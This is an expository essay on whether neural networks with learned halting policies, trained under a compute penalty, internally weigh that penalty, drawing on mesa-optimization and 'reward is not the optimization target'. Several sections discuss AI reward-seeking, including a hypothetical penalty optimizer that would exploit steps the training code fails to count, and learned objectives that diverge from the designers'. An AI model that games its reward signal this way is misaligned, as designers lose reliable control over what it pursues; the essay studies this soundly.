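# Whether a halting policy trained under a compute penalty internally optimizes that penalty

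## Learned stopping, compute penalties and the two objectives in question

A neural network usually does the same amount of work on every input. Some networks can instead repeat a step of computation a variable number of times, and they learn during training when to stop. The part that decides after each step whether to stop or continue is the network's halting policy. Designers commonly train halting policies under a compute penalty, a term in the training loss or reward that penalizes computation. The penalty explains why training selected a network that stops early on easy inputs and late on hard ones, but not how the network decides when to stop. The network may estimate what more computation would gain, compare that with the added penalty, and stop when the penalty is larger. It may instead apply a learned rule that takes little compute and leads to the same decisions.

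### Networks that take a variable number of steps

A neural network turns an input into an output through a long series of arithmetic operations. These operations use weights, which are numbers adjusted during training, to compute intermediate numbers called activations from each input. During training, a loss function scores the outputs, giving worse outputs a higher loss. The training algorithm computes the gradient of the loss, which is how the loss would change if each weight moved slightly, and shifts the weights a little in the direction that lowers the loss. It repeats this many times. At run time, the weights stay fixed.

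A recurrent network repeatedly applies the same update to its state, which is a list of activations. Ordinarily it makes one update for each item in a sequence. *Adaptive Computation Time for Recurrent Neural Networks* (Graves, 2016) allows several updates on the same item and adds a small halting unit, which uses the state after each update to determine when to move on. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to Ouro, a family of language models that pass text through one stack of layers several times, with a gate after each pass that gives the probability of stopping there. *Learning When to Think* (Salla and Stepputtis, 2026) presents a version for tasks such as simulated robot control. While the simulated world stands still, the network refines its representation of the current situation up to eight times before acting.

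Language models that write out their reasoning also take a variable number of steps. They produce text one token (a word or a fragment of one) at a time, and each token takes another run of the network. OpenAI's developer guide *Reasoning models* gives a range of a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens for a single problem. Such a model needs no halting unit because it ends its reasoning by producing a special marker instead of more text.

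### Why designers charge for steps

A network with this freedom tends to use all of it. Graves noted that without a constraint the network will ponder each input for as long as it can, because pondering delays the prediction and its error. Zhu and colleagues describe a feedback loop with the same result. Later passes usually have a lower loss, so training shifts probability toward them. Those passes then receive more training and improve further, until the gate always stops at the last one. Computation also takes time and costs money. OpenAI bills developers for reasoning tokens as for any other output, and Anthropic's *Steering thinking* describes the same terms for its Claude models.

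The usual remedy adds the cost of computation to the loss. In its generic form the outer objective, the quantity that training uses to adjust the weights, is

average over inputs of [ task loss after N steps + c × N ]

where N is the number of steps the network took on that input and c is the price of a step. Graves writes the price as tau and replaces N with a closely related quantity that has a usable gradient. Salla and Stepputtis charge for the expected number of steps, which they calculate from the stopping probabilities. Nothing in the formula fixes c. Graves had to choose it by hand, found the network's behaviour quite sensitive to the choice, and remarked that a principled value would require error and computing time in a common currency, such as money.

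Many of these systems learn by reinforcement learning, in which the network acts, receives a numerical reward, and training makes the actions that led to high reward more likely. A policy maps situations to actions, or to probabilities of actions. A value function gives the expected total reward from a situation onward under a given policy. Designers subtract the compute penalty from the reward. *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) gives a common version for reasoning models, in which a correct answer receives 1 minus a small factor times its length, and a wrong answer receives 0. This differs slightly from the generic form because wrong answers carry no length penalty, so a model that will probably fail anyway loses almost nothing by continuing. *PonderNet* (Banino, Balaguer and Blundell, 2021) departs further from the generic form by training the network toward a preset distribution over step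 counts instead of penalizing each step.

### The stopping rule that the objective implies

A small example from Salla and Stepputtis, restated here in terms of loss, shows which stopping points minimize the penalized objective. Four inputs are equally common. On three of them, the loss is zero after one step and stays there. On the fourth, it is 3/4 after one step, 1/2 after two, 1/4 after three and zero after four. Each step adds a penalty of 0.1. The three easy inputs should get one step each, because a second would add 0.1 without reducing the loss. The hard input should get all four steps, which give a total of 0 + 0.4 = 0.4, compared with 0.75 + 0.1 = 0.85 for one step. A constant penalty per step is therefore enough to make the best stopping point depend on difficulty. If the penalty is above 1/4 per step, one step is best for every input.

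The general rule is to keep computing while the expected reduction in loss from further computation exceeds the penalty for it. The difference is the value of computation, a concept that *Learning to select computations* (2017) takes from 1991 work by Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald. When no computation has positive value, the ideal reasoner stops and acts.

"Further computation" has to cover everything still to come, and not only the next step. Salla and Stepputtis give a case in which the result is worth 0 after one step, 0 after two and 3 after three, with a price of 1 per step. The second step gains nothing, so a rule that looks one step ahead stops at once and ends with −1. Going on to the third step ends with 3 − 3 = 0, which is better. The one-step rule is safe if each step gains no more than the one before it. Without that assumption the exact rule works backwards from the last permitted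 step. Write L(n) for the expected loss on stopping after n steps, and B(n) for the lowest total still attainable from there, counting only charges yet to come. Then

B(n) = the smaller of L(n) and c + B(n+1)

and the network should stop when L(n) is the smaller. Hay, Russell and colleagues (2012), in *Selecting Computations*, studied programs that run simulations before choosing a move, where the result of each simulation is uncertain. They proved that whenever the one-step rule would compute further, the optimal policy would too. The one-step rule can thus err by stopping too early, and never by going on too long.

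The rule is also idealized because it depends on later losses, which a network can only estimate from its activations. *Knowing When to Stop Thinking* (2026) constructs pairs of planning problems that show identical progress at every depth but have different best stopping points. A rule that uses only the progress signal must treat both problems alike, so it stops at the wrong point on at least one. This limit applies to any halting policy, whatever its internal mechanism.

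### What training optimizes and what the network optimizes

The training process optimizes the penalized objective. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes what a system is optimized to do from what it optimizes for, if anything. For example, a designer optimizes a bottle cap to keep water in a bottle, but the cap itself runs no search. In the paper, an optimizer is a system that searches through possible outputs or plans for those that score well on an objective represented inside it, and a trained network that does this is a mesa-optimizer. This definition concerns internal structure, so good results do not establish that a system is an optimizer.

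Hubinger and colleagues also point out that once training has finished, the network's output no longer depends on the outer objective. Changing the compute penalty in the training code at that point would not change where the network stops. The outer objective includes the penalty by construction, while the inner objective, if it exists, may include the same penalty or something that only correlated with it during training.

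### Three accounts of well-judged stopping

Judged by its behavior, a learned stopping policy can seem to allocate compute well. Salla and Stepputtis forced their trained policies to act after a single refinement, either at the moments where the policy had chosen to refine longest or at random moments. Averaged over nine tasks, the cuts at long-refinement moments lowered the reward by 0.089 and the random cuts lowered it by 0.043. Most of that gap arose because the targeted cuts removed more steps, but a gap of 0.012 remained after Salla and Stepputtis matched the number of steps removed. On at least some tasks, the policy used its steps where they helped. Several quite different mechanisms could produce this result.

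The network may have learned an amortized rule, a direct mapping from its activations to "stop" or "continue". *Tutorial on amortized optimization* (Amos, 2022) describes the general technique of training a model to predict the solution of an optimization problem from a description of it, instead of solving each new case from scratch. In one example, the model takes 0.4 milliseconds on a batch of problems that a conventional solver needs 8 seconds to solve equally well. A fully amortized model does not evaluate the objective after training. An amortized halting rule might amount to "long inputs get four steps" or "stop when the state has settled". A higher compute penalty during training would have made the rule stop sooner, but the network need not represent the penalty or the expected gain from continuing.

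Ouro's exit gate is close to a pure case of learned stopping. In the last stage of training, Zhu and colleagues froze the language model and trained only the gate. The training label was to continue if the latest pass had lowered the loss by more than 0.005, and to exit otherwise. The code that made the labels did this comparison. The gate itself computes one weighted sum of the activations and converts it to a probability. Because the rest of the network was frozen, the threshold can have affected only the gate's weights.

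Alternatively, the network may compare learned values that already include the compute penalty. Hay and colleagues treat deliberation as a decision problem in which each computation gives a reward of −c and stopping gives the expected value of the action then chosen. A network that learned from such rewards could estimate the value of stopping now and the value of continuing, and follow the larger. For the hard input in the four-input example after one step, with value defined as 1 minus the loss, stopping is worth 0.25 and continuing is worth 0.7 (1 for the eventual result minus 0.3 for three more steps). This network compares consequences at run time, but it need not represent the penalty separately from the value of the result. A final result worth 0.85, with a penalty of 0.05 per step, would also give 0.7.

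Weighing the penalty at run time requires more of the network, which must estimate how much further computation would lower the loss, represent the penalty separately, and stop when the penalty outweighs the gain. On the hard input, it would compare an expected fall in loss of 0.75 with a penalty of 0.3. Raising the internal penalty would then shift its stopping points in a predictable direction, because Salla and Stepputtis prove that the best number of steps never rises with the penalty if the results available at each depth stay the same. It is less clear whether such a network would count as a mesa-optimizer, since choosing between stopping and continuing is about the smallest search possible. Hubinger and colleagues leave open whether search is necessary or sufficient for the coherent objectives that concern them.

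The same training could produce any of these networks. The penalized loss depends only on the outputs and the number of steps, so three networks that give the same outputs and stop at the same points on every training input have the same loss, whatever happens inside them.

A visible value estimate also does not establish whether the policy optimizes the penalty internally, because the policy may not use the estimate. Salla and Stepputtis's network has an output at each depth that predicts future reward, and the difference between successive predictions looks very much like an estimate of what another step gains. But the halting unit does not take these predictions as input, and they prove that replacing the predictions with arbitrary numbers would not change when the trained policy stops. The proof does not rule out some other estimate of gain among the activations that the halting unit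 does take as input. In POGP, an earlier robot-control method that Salla and Stepputtis use for comparison, computation does depend on the predicted values and ends once successive predicted gains become small.

### What turns on the answer

On familiar inputs, at the training price, it makes little practical difference which account is true. The accounts come apart when conditions change.

Suppose the penalty per step in the four-input example rises from 0.1 to 0.3, so that one step is now best for every input. An amortized rule would still give the hard input four steps. A network with the old penalty folded into its values would do the same, since 0.7 still exceeds 0.25. A network that represents gain and penalty separately could adapt without retraining, but only if the new penalty reaches its internal representation of the old one. A larger compute bill would not be enough, because it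 doesn't change the network's activations. Some deployed systems have an input that might convey the change. Anthropic lets developers choose an effort level for Claude and writes the chosen value into the prompt, where it can affect the model's activations. Anthropic's guide also describes Claude as reasoning "where it judges reasoning will help", which sounds like weighing gain against penalty at run time. But a learned association between effort levels, types of question and lengths of reasoning would fit that description equally well.

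Banino and colleagues trained PonderNet to tell whether a list contains an odd or an even number of ones, using lists with up to 48 nonzero entries, and tested it on lists with 49 to 96. It took about five steps on the test lists, almost twice as many as on lists like those in training, and remained almost perfectly accurate. A network that weighed the benefit of more steps against the compute penalty would do this if its estimates of the benefit stayed accurate on the test lists, but so would a network that stopped when it finished counting.

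Other learned stopping habits transfer less well to larger budgets. In *Budget Internalization*, Zavidnyi, Kovrigin and colleagues (2026) trained small reasoning models under a hard cap on tokens, with no reward for a response that hit the cap before giving an answer. One of the models, Qwen3.5-4B, was trained with a cap of about 4,000 tokens. On competition mathematics, it then beat its original version by 34.8 percentage points when both had 4,000 tokens, but trailed it by 30.2 points when both had 64,000. With the larger allowance, the trained model still used only about 5,000 tokens on average, against 27,000 for the original. A hard cap differs from a compute penalty, but the result shows that a training condition can keep affecting when a model stops after the condition is removed. When Zavidnyi and colleagues made the model continue past its chosen stopping point, its accuracy on these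 problems under the 64,000-token limit did not improve. A model that correctly estimated how little it would gain by continuing would also have stopped there, so the early stopping does not show that the model was following a fixed rule that ignored the benefit of continuing.

Even if a network does optimize an internal compute penalty, that penalty may differ from the designers' outside the conditions of training. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that learns to reach doors in mazes where every door happens to be red. It may have learned to seek doors or to seek red things, and we could tell which only in a maze with blue doors. Similarly, a reasoning model penalized for every token might have learned an internal penalty on the length of what it writes, or on the number of separate points it checks. These two quantities would rise and fall together during training, but on a task where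 a short answer needs many checks, the model would stop at a different point depending on which one it had learned to penalize.

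## Arguments from how training works

A compute penalty can affect a network only by changing its weights during training. *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), by the alignment researcher Alex Turner, starts from the same fact about rewards and concludes that agents trained by reinforcement learning will usually not come to pursue reward itself. Much of the argument also applies to penalties, as do some of the replies to it.

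### How a reward acts on a network

The training algorithm uses a reward to calculate how to change the weights. This calculation works even if the network doesn't receive the reward as an input or represent it.

Turner then argues that each change training makes builds on what the network was already computing. Suppose a robot earns reward by putting trash in a can. Its activations at that moment mostly concern the trash, the can and its own arm, so training strengthens connections such as the one between detecting trash and reaching for it. Training could most directly strengthen a tendency to act to get reward if that tendency were already active when the reward arrived. Turner sees no special reason to expect that tendency early in training, just as we would not expect a robot working in a blue room to start acting for the sake of blue walls.

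One objection is that training selects for agents that get a lot of reward. Turner replies that it selects just as strongly for whatever goes along with reward, which in the earlier maze example would include reaching red things. Turner adds that evolution selected for genetic fitness without producing creatures that pursue it. The evolution example shows that selection for something doesn't always produce pursuit of it, but not how often it does.

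*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tracked this kind of selection in a language model as it learned to solve grade-school math problems by reinforcement learning. The traits were features found by a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's activations into many components, each active on relatively few inputs. The study used the Price equation from evolutionary biology, which splits the change in a trait's average level into two parts. The first comes from changes in how often the model gives each answer, and the second from changes in how strongly the same answer activates the feature. When the experimenters held the second part at zero, a feature's initial correlation with reward was associated with whether training raised or lowered its average level, although the size and course of the change differed between features. A halting policy could similarly come to rely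 on anything in the activations that tends to accompany a well-timed stop.

### The same argument for a compute penalty

In the earlier four-input example, the reward is 1 minus the loss, minus 0.1 for each step taken. Suppose a reinforcement learning algorithm samples stopping after one step and after four. The rewards are 0.9 and 0.6 on an easy input, and 0.15 and 0.6 on the hard input. A common kind of algorithm compares each reward with the average for the same input, so stopping early scores 0.15 above average on the easy input and 0.225 below average on the hard one. Training therefore makes early stopping more likely on the easy input and less likely on the hard one.

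The penalty helped determine those numbers, but it affects the network only through the resulting change in its weights. If hard inputs are usually longer, the network could fit both updates by learning to continue on longer inputs. It could also fit them by learning to continue while its state is still changing, or by estimating how much the next steps will gain. Networks like Graves's learn from the gradient of a penalized loss instead of by trial and error, but Turner notes that a loss also acts by changing what the network computes.

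A halting policy can weigh computation against loss without trying to minimize the recorded compute penalty. Turner calls an agent a reward optimizer if it would reliably choose reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward. The corresponding optimizer of a compute penalty would try to minimize the recorded penalty, so if it found steps that the training code failed to count, it would take them freely. A halting policy might instead treat steps as undesirable in themselves and weigh that against the expected gain, whether or not the training code counts them. Turner could therefore be right that trained agents rarely pursue the training signal, and some halting policies could still weigh computation against loss at run time.

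### Agents that do optimize reward

Some agents optimize reward because their designers built them to. Value iteration keeps a table of how much future reward each situation offers, updates each entry from its neighbors, and picks the action that leads to the highest value. Chess and Go programs such as AlphaZero search through possible moves using learned estimates of who will win. In 2023 Turner added a note limiting his essay's argument to model-free policy gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly from rewards without learning to predict the consequences of actions. The argument therefore doesn't cover a halting policy designed to compare predicted gains, as POGP is.

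Turner also considers theorems that guarantee an optimal policy under certain conditions. These typically require the agent to try every action in every situation, which Turner notes would soon destroy a real agent. This problem is much smaller for stopping decisions. Salla and Stepputtis's network refines its state at most eight times, so training can safely try every stopping depth in many situations. A halting policy may therefore come much closer to the optimum than a general agent would. But the theorems concern which action the policy takes, so a lookup table containing the best depth for every input would satisfy them without weighing anything.

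A further reply applies even to model-free methods, because the network they train may contain an algorithm that optimizes reward. Imagine two levers, only one of which gives a reward, and suppose the rewarding lever changes from time to time. A simple network with no memory learns to pull one lever and keeps pulling it after the change. A recurrent network that receives its recent rewards as inputs can learn to infer that a change has occurred. After a few failures it switches levers, even though its weights are fixed. The trained network behaves as if it has a model of the levers, although its training algorithm had none. In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, Simmons-Edler, Badman and Rajan (2026) trained recurrent agents with a model-free method in a simulated foraging world, and found that the agents remembered food patches and developed implicit planning. Researchers have also found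 signs of planning in a network trained on the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban.

These cases show that model-free training does not rule out weighing a compute penalty at run time, and they suggest when to expect it. The recurrent network benefited from tracking rewards because they varied during training and it could observe them. In many systems with a compute penalty, the penalty per step stays the same throughout training and never appears in the input. A network might then estimate the gain from another step and compare it with a fixed threshold in its weights, but it would gain nothing from representing the penalty as a quantity it could adjust. If the penalty varied and appeared in the input, a network that used it would get a lower loss. Even then, the network might learn a direct association between penalties and stopping points, just as a simple counter that switches levers after five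 failures could perform as well as a more elaborate inference.

Turner also weakened the argument in a November 2022 edit, which withdrew the general claim that reward strengthens the computations that came before it and kept only the claim that reward makes certain actions more likely in certain situations. Turner expects generally intelligent agents to care about reward to some extent, as a secondary motive, and does not rule out an algorithm that reliably trains reward optimizers. The essay does not analyze reinforcement learning that starts from a pretrained language model, and this matters for reasoning models because of what pretraining teaches. Graves's networks started with random weights and had no concept of resource use. A language model has already learned from human writing about deadlines, budgets and wasted effort, so it may already contain computations about the resources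 that continuing would use, which training could then strengthen.

### What varied training favors

Turner also concedes that, when training covers a wide range of tasks, mazes and sonnets might both strengthen a tendency to think about reward, while each strengthens its own specialized skills only in its own setting. *Physics of RL* models this idea mathematically. It divides a language model's attempts at a task into those where it reasons about how to get reward and those where it does not, and gives each approach its own skill level and rate of improvement. In the model, the more similar two environments are, the more learning in one carries over to the other.

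With a single environment, reward-seeking becomes dominant if it starts out more skilled than the direct approach and the direct approach does not improve too fast, or if reward-seeking improves fast enough to catch up. Adding environments favors reward-seeking further if it gives an advantage on average and transfers between environments at least as well as direct skills do. The rarer it is at the start, the more varied the training must be for it to become dominant. These results depend on strong simplifying assumptions, such as that getting better at a task directly does not improve reward-seeking attempts.

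Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) develops a more general framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, which measures the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, and tests it on several reinforcement learning setups. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of training compute, more varied training favors strategies that work across environments, including reward-seeking.

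Weighing computation at run time is such a strategy. A network that could estimate the gain from another step in any task would not need separate stopping rules for algebra and programming. But "stop when the answer has settled" also works across many tasks, and training on more varied tasks would strengthen it too. The prediction is therefore a reason to expect general stopping rules rather than narrow ones, but it doesn't show that a general rule will represent the compute penalty. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* similarly describes reward-seeking as one of a family of simple motives that do equally well in training, none of them certain to arise. Experiments on reward-seeking have had mixed results. Apollo Research and OpenAI found that it grew during the training of one model, but *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) did not find this effect in the open model Olmo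 3.

A compute penalty complicates the argument that training favors reward-seeking. *Physics of RL* assumes that reward-seeking always does well in training, but sets aside penalties on the length of reasoning. A model that writes out what its grader will reward before solving a problem uses more tokens than one that simply solves it. Under a length penalty, this habit increases reward only if it improves the answer enough to outweigh the penalty on the extra tokens.

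### When stopping counts as optimization

Hubinger and colleagues count a system as an optimizer only if it searches through a set of candidates and scores them with an explicitly represented objective. Every halting policy has at least two candidates, stopping and continuing, so whether it qualifies depends on the search and the objective. Ouro's exit gate only computes a weighted sum, so it seems to have neither. We could rewrite that sum as a comparison of a score for stopping and a score for continuing, but we could do the same for any yes-or-no classifier, and Hubinger and colleagues say that image classifiers do not, in general, optimize.

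A network that estimates the values of stopping and continuing compares both options, but it may not represent the objective from which those values derive. A network that compares the expected gain from continuing with a separate penalty comes closer to internal optimization, though it searches only two options. The clearest case would be a network that predicted its loss at each of eight possible stopping points, added the penalty for reaching each one, and chose the lowest total.

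Hubinger and colleagues use "behavioral objective" for the objective that a system appears to pursue, judging by its behavior. Even a bottle cap has one, because we can describe it as maximizing a score that is 1 when it does what it does and 0 otherwise. If a halting policy always stopped at the best point, the penalized loss would be a natural choice of behavioral objective for it. The mesa-objective is the one that a mesa-optimizer actually uses in its search, so a halting policy that does no search has none.

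A network might also search for its answer but stop by a simple rule. For example, it might compare routes through a maze and stop when one reaches the exit. It would then be a mesa-optimizer whose objective concerns routes and does not include the compute penalty. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that "optimizer" has no general and precise definition, which makes borderline cases like the two-option comparison hard to settle.

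### Whether compute penalties discourage internal search

Hubinger and colleagues see optimization as work that either the training process or the trained network can do. Training can find good responses in advance and store them in the weights, or it can produce a network that looks for good responses at run time. They measure this work in bits, where each bit halves the set of remaining options. Suppose the network faces D situations, each needing a completely different policy. Training has P bits to spend, and building a network that can do x bits of optimization at run time uses up f(x) of them. The total applied to each situation is then

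(P − f(x)) / D + x

Training has to divide its remaining optimization among all D situations, while the network can apply all of its run-time optimization to the current one. An extra bit of run-time optimization is therefore worthwhile if building it takes fewer than D extra bits of training, so a greater variety of situations favors internal search.

The formula does not penalize the compute used to run the network. If each bit of run-time optimization also adds a penalty of k, measured in the same units as the total, then one more bit is worth having only if the optimization it requires during training, divided by D, is less than 1 − k. Once k reaches 1, no amount of variety makes run-time optimization worthwhile. This agrees with the paper's hypothesis that penalizing a network's running time should discourage mesa-optimizers, because it pushes training to work out useful rules in advance.

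Penalizing the length of a network's description should have the opposite effect from penalizing compute. A long list of turns can guide a network through one large maze, but a general method for finding paths may take less space to specify and will work in every maze. Training that favors short descriptions may therefore favor search. Hubinger and colleagues cite penalties on a network's weights as one source of a preference for short descriptions. A designer who uses both a weight penalty and a compute penalty may be pushing the network both toward and away from search.

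The paper also presents a conjecture, which it calls speculative, that neither the smallest Boolean circuit (a network of simple logic gates) that solves a problem nor the one with the fewest layers can ever be a mesa-optimizer. Even if this is true, we can infer little from it about a network with a halting policy. Designers fix the size of such a network before training, and a penalty on how often it runs does not make it the smallest network that could do the job.

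The option to take extra steps also makes internal search easier for a network. Hubinger and colleagues argue that a network able to save intermediate results, such as a recurrent network, can spread a long calculation over time. The compute penalty discourages search by penalizing those extra steps. Which effect is stronger depends on the size of the penalty and on how much the search improves the result.

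The hypothesis concerns search in general, but applied to stopping, it means that a penalty on computation should also discourage computation spent on deciding when to stop. The four-input example shows how large this effect could be. The ideal policy takes one step on each easy input and four on the hard one, for an average total of 0.175. Always taking one step gives 0.2875. Suppose the network finds the ideal stopping points by deliberating after every step except the fourth, which is the last one allowed. It then deliberates once on each easy input and three times on the hard one, or 1.5 times on average. If each deliberation is penalized as much as a step, the average total rises to 0.325, which is worse than always taking one step without deliberating. Deliberating gives a lower total than that simpler policy only if the penalty per deliberation is below 0.075, three quarters of the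 penalty for a step.

This result changes if the network can remember its decision to take all four steps on the hard input. It would then deliberate only once per input, and the average total would be 0.275, slightly better than always taking one step. An amortized rule that recognized the hard input using almost no compute would still do better than both, with a total close to 0.175.

### What the price covers

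This argument holds only if deliberation increases the penalty, and often it does not. The penalties in Graves and in Salla and Stepputtis count steps. Each step takes the same amount of arithmetic whatever the network calculates in it, so a network can estimate the gain from another step without adding to its penalty. If deliberation adds no penalty in the four-input example, the deliberating network and the amortized rule both score 0.175, so the compute penalty does not favor either one during training.

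Deliberation about whether to halt is limited even when it isn't penalized. Weights and activations used to estimate the value of continuing can't be used to solve the task, which matters most in a small network. Each step also has a fixed number of layers, which limits how long a chain of reasoning it can contain. But comparing the gain from continuing with the penalty takes very little computation once the network has both numbers. Estimating the gain is harder, though a network that already tracks its progress on the task may have most of what it needs.

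Training does penalize longer deliberation. If a network tried to predict what its next three steps would achieve by simulating them exactly, the simulation would take about as much computation as the steps themselves and would already produce their result. Looking ahead is useful only if it takes less computation than the steps, and that requires an approximation. Training can supply one, such as a learned association between the current state and the improvement that usually follows. A network that weighs further computation at run time is therefore likely to contain an amortized estimate of the gain.

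A length penalty on a reasoning model counts only the tokens the model writes. It discourages the model from writing a paragraph about whether to check its answer again, but not from making the same judgment in its activations while producing the next token. A model whose written reasoning never mentions the penalty for continuing may therefore still estimate it internally.

### Deciding whether to think

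Even a network with spare steps for deliberation would face the regress of metareasoning (reasoning about one's own reasoning), as any reasoner with limited time does. To decide whether more thought is worthwhile, it has to think about the value of thinking. That also takes time, so it should first decide whether that is worthwhile, and so on without end. The regress ends only if some level follows a rule without evaluating it.

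Russell and Wefald (1991) end the regress with approximations that let an agent estimate the value of a computation without much further computation. The agent looks only one computation ahead and assumes that this computation will revise the estimated value of only one action. It also treats the effect of delay separately from the value of the action, so it can subtract a simple time penalty.

Suppose an agent's best current move is worth 0.6 and an alternative has an estimated value of 0.5. Further analysis will revise that estimate to either 0.3 or 0.7, which are equally likely. The agent will keep its original move and gain nothing if the new estimate is 0.3, or switch and gain 0.1 if it is 0.7. The expected gain is 0.05, so the analysis is worthwhile at a compute penalty of 0.02 but not at 0.1. If the analysis could raise the estimate only to 0.58, it would be worth nothing, because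 it could not change the agent's choice.

The agent still needs to know how likely each revision is. Russell and Wefald proposed learning this from experience, by recording how much similar computations had changed earlier estimates. At run time, their agent uses a fixed formula to compare the learned estimate of the gain from further computation with the time it would take. A neural network could work the same way, with training supplying the estimate of the gain.

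## What evidence would show a network weighing computation against loss

On inputs like those in training, a network that weighs the reduction in loss from further computation against the compute penalty can behave exactly like one that follows a simpler learned rule. Evidence to distinguish them therefore has to come from testing unfamiliar inputs, changing the penalty, or examining the network's internals.

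### A worked example

Suppose a network's expected loss on some input after one to five steps is 0.50, 0.30, 0.20, 0.16 and 0.15, and each step adds a compute penalty of 0.05. The second step reduces the loss by 0.20, the third by 0.10, the fourth by 0.04 and the fifth by 0.01. A network that weighs the reduction in loss against the penalty stops after step 3, because the fourth step would reduce the loss by less than 0.05. A network with the rule "stop once the expected loss is below 0.25" also stops after step 3, when the loss reaches 0.20, but its rule uses neither the reduction in loss nor the penalty.

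The weigher and the threshold rule behave differently on an unsolvable input. If the loss stays at 0.90 however long the network computes, the weigher stops at step 1 because a second step would not reduce the loss. The threshold rule never stops unless the designer has set a maximum number of steps. The two also behave differently when the compute penalty changes. If the network's input specifies a penalty of 0.15 per step, the weigher stops at step 2 in the original example, because the second step reduces the loss by 0.20 and the third would reduce it by only 0.10. The threshold rule still stops at step 3.

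A network that compares learned values that already include the old compute penalty behaves like one that weighs computation against loss on the unsolvable input, but like one that follows a fixed rule when the penalty changes. With accurate estimates, it stops at once on the unsolvable input because stopping is worth 0.10 and one more step would leave 0.05. Under the new penalty, it still compares values learned with a penalty of 0.05, so it stops at step 3.

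### Looking one step ahead and looking further

Now suppose the loss after each of four steps is 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.00, and the penalty is again 0.05 per step. The total of loss and penalty is 0.20 after four steps, against 0.55 after one. A network that weighs loss against the penalty but predicts only one step ahead would stop at step 1, because the second step doesn't lower the loss. One that predicts further ahead would continue, because the loss eventually falls by 0.50 and three more steps add a penalty of only 0.15. A network that had memorized a count of four steps would reach the same total without predicting anything. So would one that used the threshold rule, which continues whenever the loss is high, whether or not it is about to fall.

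The table shows where each network stops, assuming that its estimates are accurate.

| How the network decides | Original input | Unsolvable input | Original input, new price of 0.15 | Loss falls only at step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops once expected loss is below 0.25 | 3 | never | 3 | 4 |
| Compares values that include the old price | 3 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Weighs the next step's gain against the price | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
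| Weighs all later gains against the price | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 |

Plateaus like this one are common in practice. Hay and colleagues point out that changing a decision often takes more than one computation, so the first may gain nothing. Svegliato, Wray and Zilberstein, in *Meta-Level Control of Anytime Algorithms with Online Performance Prediction*, compared two controllers for algorithms that gradually improve a solution and can return the current one at any time. One controller predicted only the next solution, and the other looked for the best solution at any later time. On route-planning problems of several sizes, the first controller lost between 14% and 37% of the achievable utility on average, and the second lost less than 2%. Stopping early on a plateau is therefore weak evidence against weighing, since the network may be weighing computation against loss but forecasting only a short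 way ahead.

Longer forecasts matter most when the compute penalty is low. In a guessing task in *Learning to select computations*, the exact value of computation at a penalty of 0.1 was the one-step gain minus the penalty. At 0.001, a good approximation also needed the value of perfect information, which is the gain from learning everything relevant to the decision. A test for longer forecasts should therefore use a low penalty. On the plateau above, policies using one-step forecasts and policies using longer ones both stop at step 1 once the penalty exceeds about 0.17.

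A memorized step count is a form of what Svegliato and colleagues call fixed allocation, in which a system chooses its stopping point before it starts and never revises it. Reasoning models may do something similar. The survey *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that a linear model can predict the number of reasoning tokens from the activations at the marker that opens the reasoning. The reasoning model could have weighed several possible lengths in advance, or it could have learned which kinds of question usually need long answers. Changing the compute penalty would help to distinguish these explanations. At a penalty of 0.20 per step, the last three steps on the plateau add 0.60 in penalty and reduce the loss by only 0.50, so a network that weighed lengths in advance would choose one step, while a memorized count would still be four.

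### Test 1: the expected gain is decodable

Researchers can use a probe, a simple model trained to predict a quantity from a network's activations, to look for an estimate of the expected gain. However, the gain usually varies with other quantities. In the original example, the expected loss falls from 0.50 after step 1 to 0.16 after step 4, while the next step's gain falls from 0.20 to 0.01. A probe could therefore predict the gain quite well by reading the expected loss, which the threshold rule also needs. It could likewise predict the gain from the network's confidence or the difficulty of the input.

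*Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) shows that probes can score above chance even when the activations lack the feature that defines the concept, and that they do better as other features become more strongly correlated with it. The test data should therefore include inputs with the same loss but different gains. The original input and the plateau both have a loss of 0.50 after step 1, but the next step gains 0.20 on the original and nothing on the plateau. Another check is to train the same probe on randomly assigned labels. If it does almost as well on those, its success may come from its capacity to memorize. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (Truong, 2026) attributes this check to Hewitt and Liang.

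Even if a probe passes these checks, the network may not use the estimate. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) describes a small network that adds three numbers. One hidden unit holds the sum of the first two numbers, another holds the third number, and another holds the total. The output depends only on the unit that holds the total. A probe can read the sum of the first two numbers perfectly, but changing the unit that holds that sum would not affect the output. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that in a larger network, such information might be left over from earlier processing.

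The same thing happens in large language models. *Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) examines models completing rhyming couplets. In the largest model of each of three families, a probe at the line break could predict the rhyme word the model would later write. Ma and Rui then replaced the activations at the line break with those from a poem with a different rhyme. This switched Gemma-3-27B to the new rhyme up to 63% of the time but had almost no effect on Qwen3-32B or Llama-3.1-70B, which relied on the last word of the first line instead.

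A decodable gain therefore excludes none of the three accounts. A network with an amortized rule might contain an estimate of the gain that doesn't affect its halting decision. The gain might also be decodable from a network whose values already include the penalty. When one more step is the best plan, the difference between that network's two values equals the gain minus 0.05, so a probe can recover the gain by adding a constant. Failing to decode the gain is more informative. *Representation in large language models* (2025) argues that if every probe fails, the network is probably relying on something like a look-up table, though a better probe might later succeed and overturn that conclusion. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) recommends using probes only to generate hypotheses, which researchers should then test by intervening on the network.

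### Test 2: the network represents a price

If the compute penalty per step never changed during training, a probe for it has no variation to predict. Researchers can instead look for a fixed threshold in the weights, such as a bias, but they must also work out what the network compares with it. A threshold of 0.05 on the expected reduction in loss from another step acts as a penalty per step, but a threshold of 0.25 on the expected loss itself does not, even though the compute penalty may have determined its value during training.

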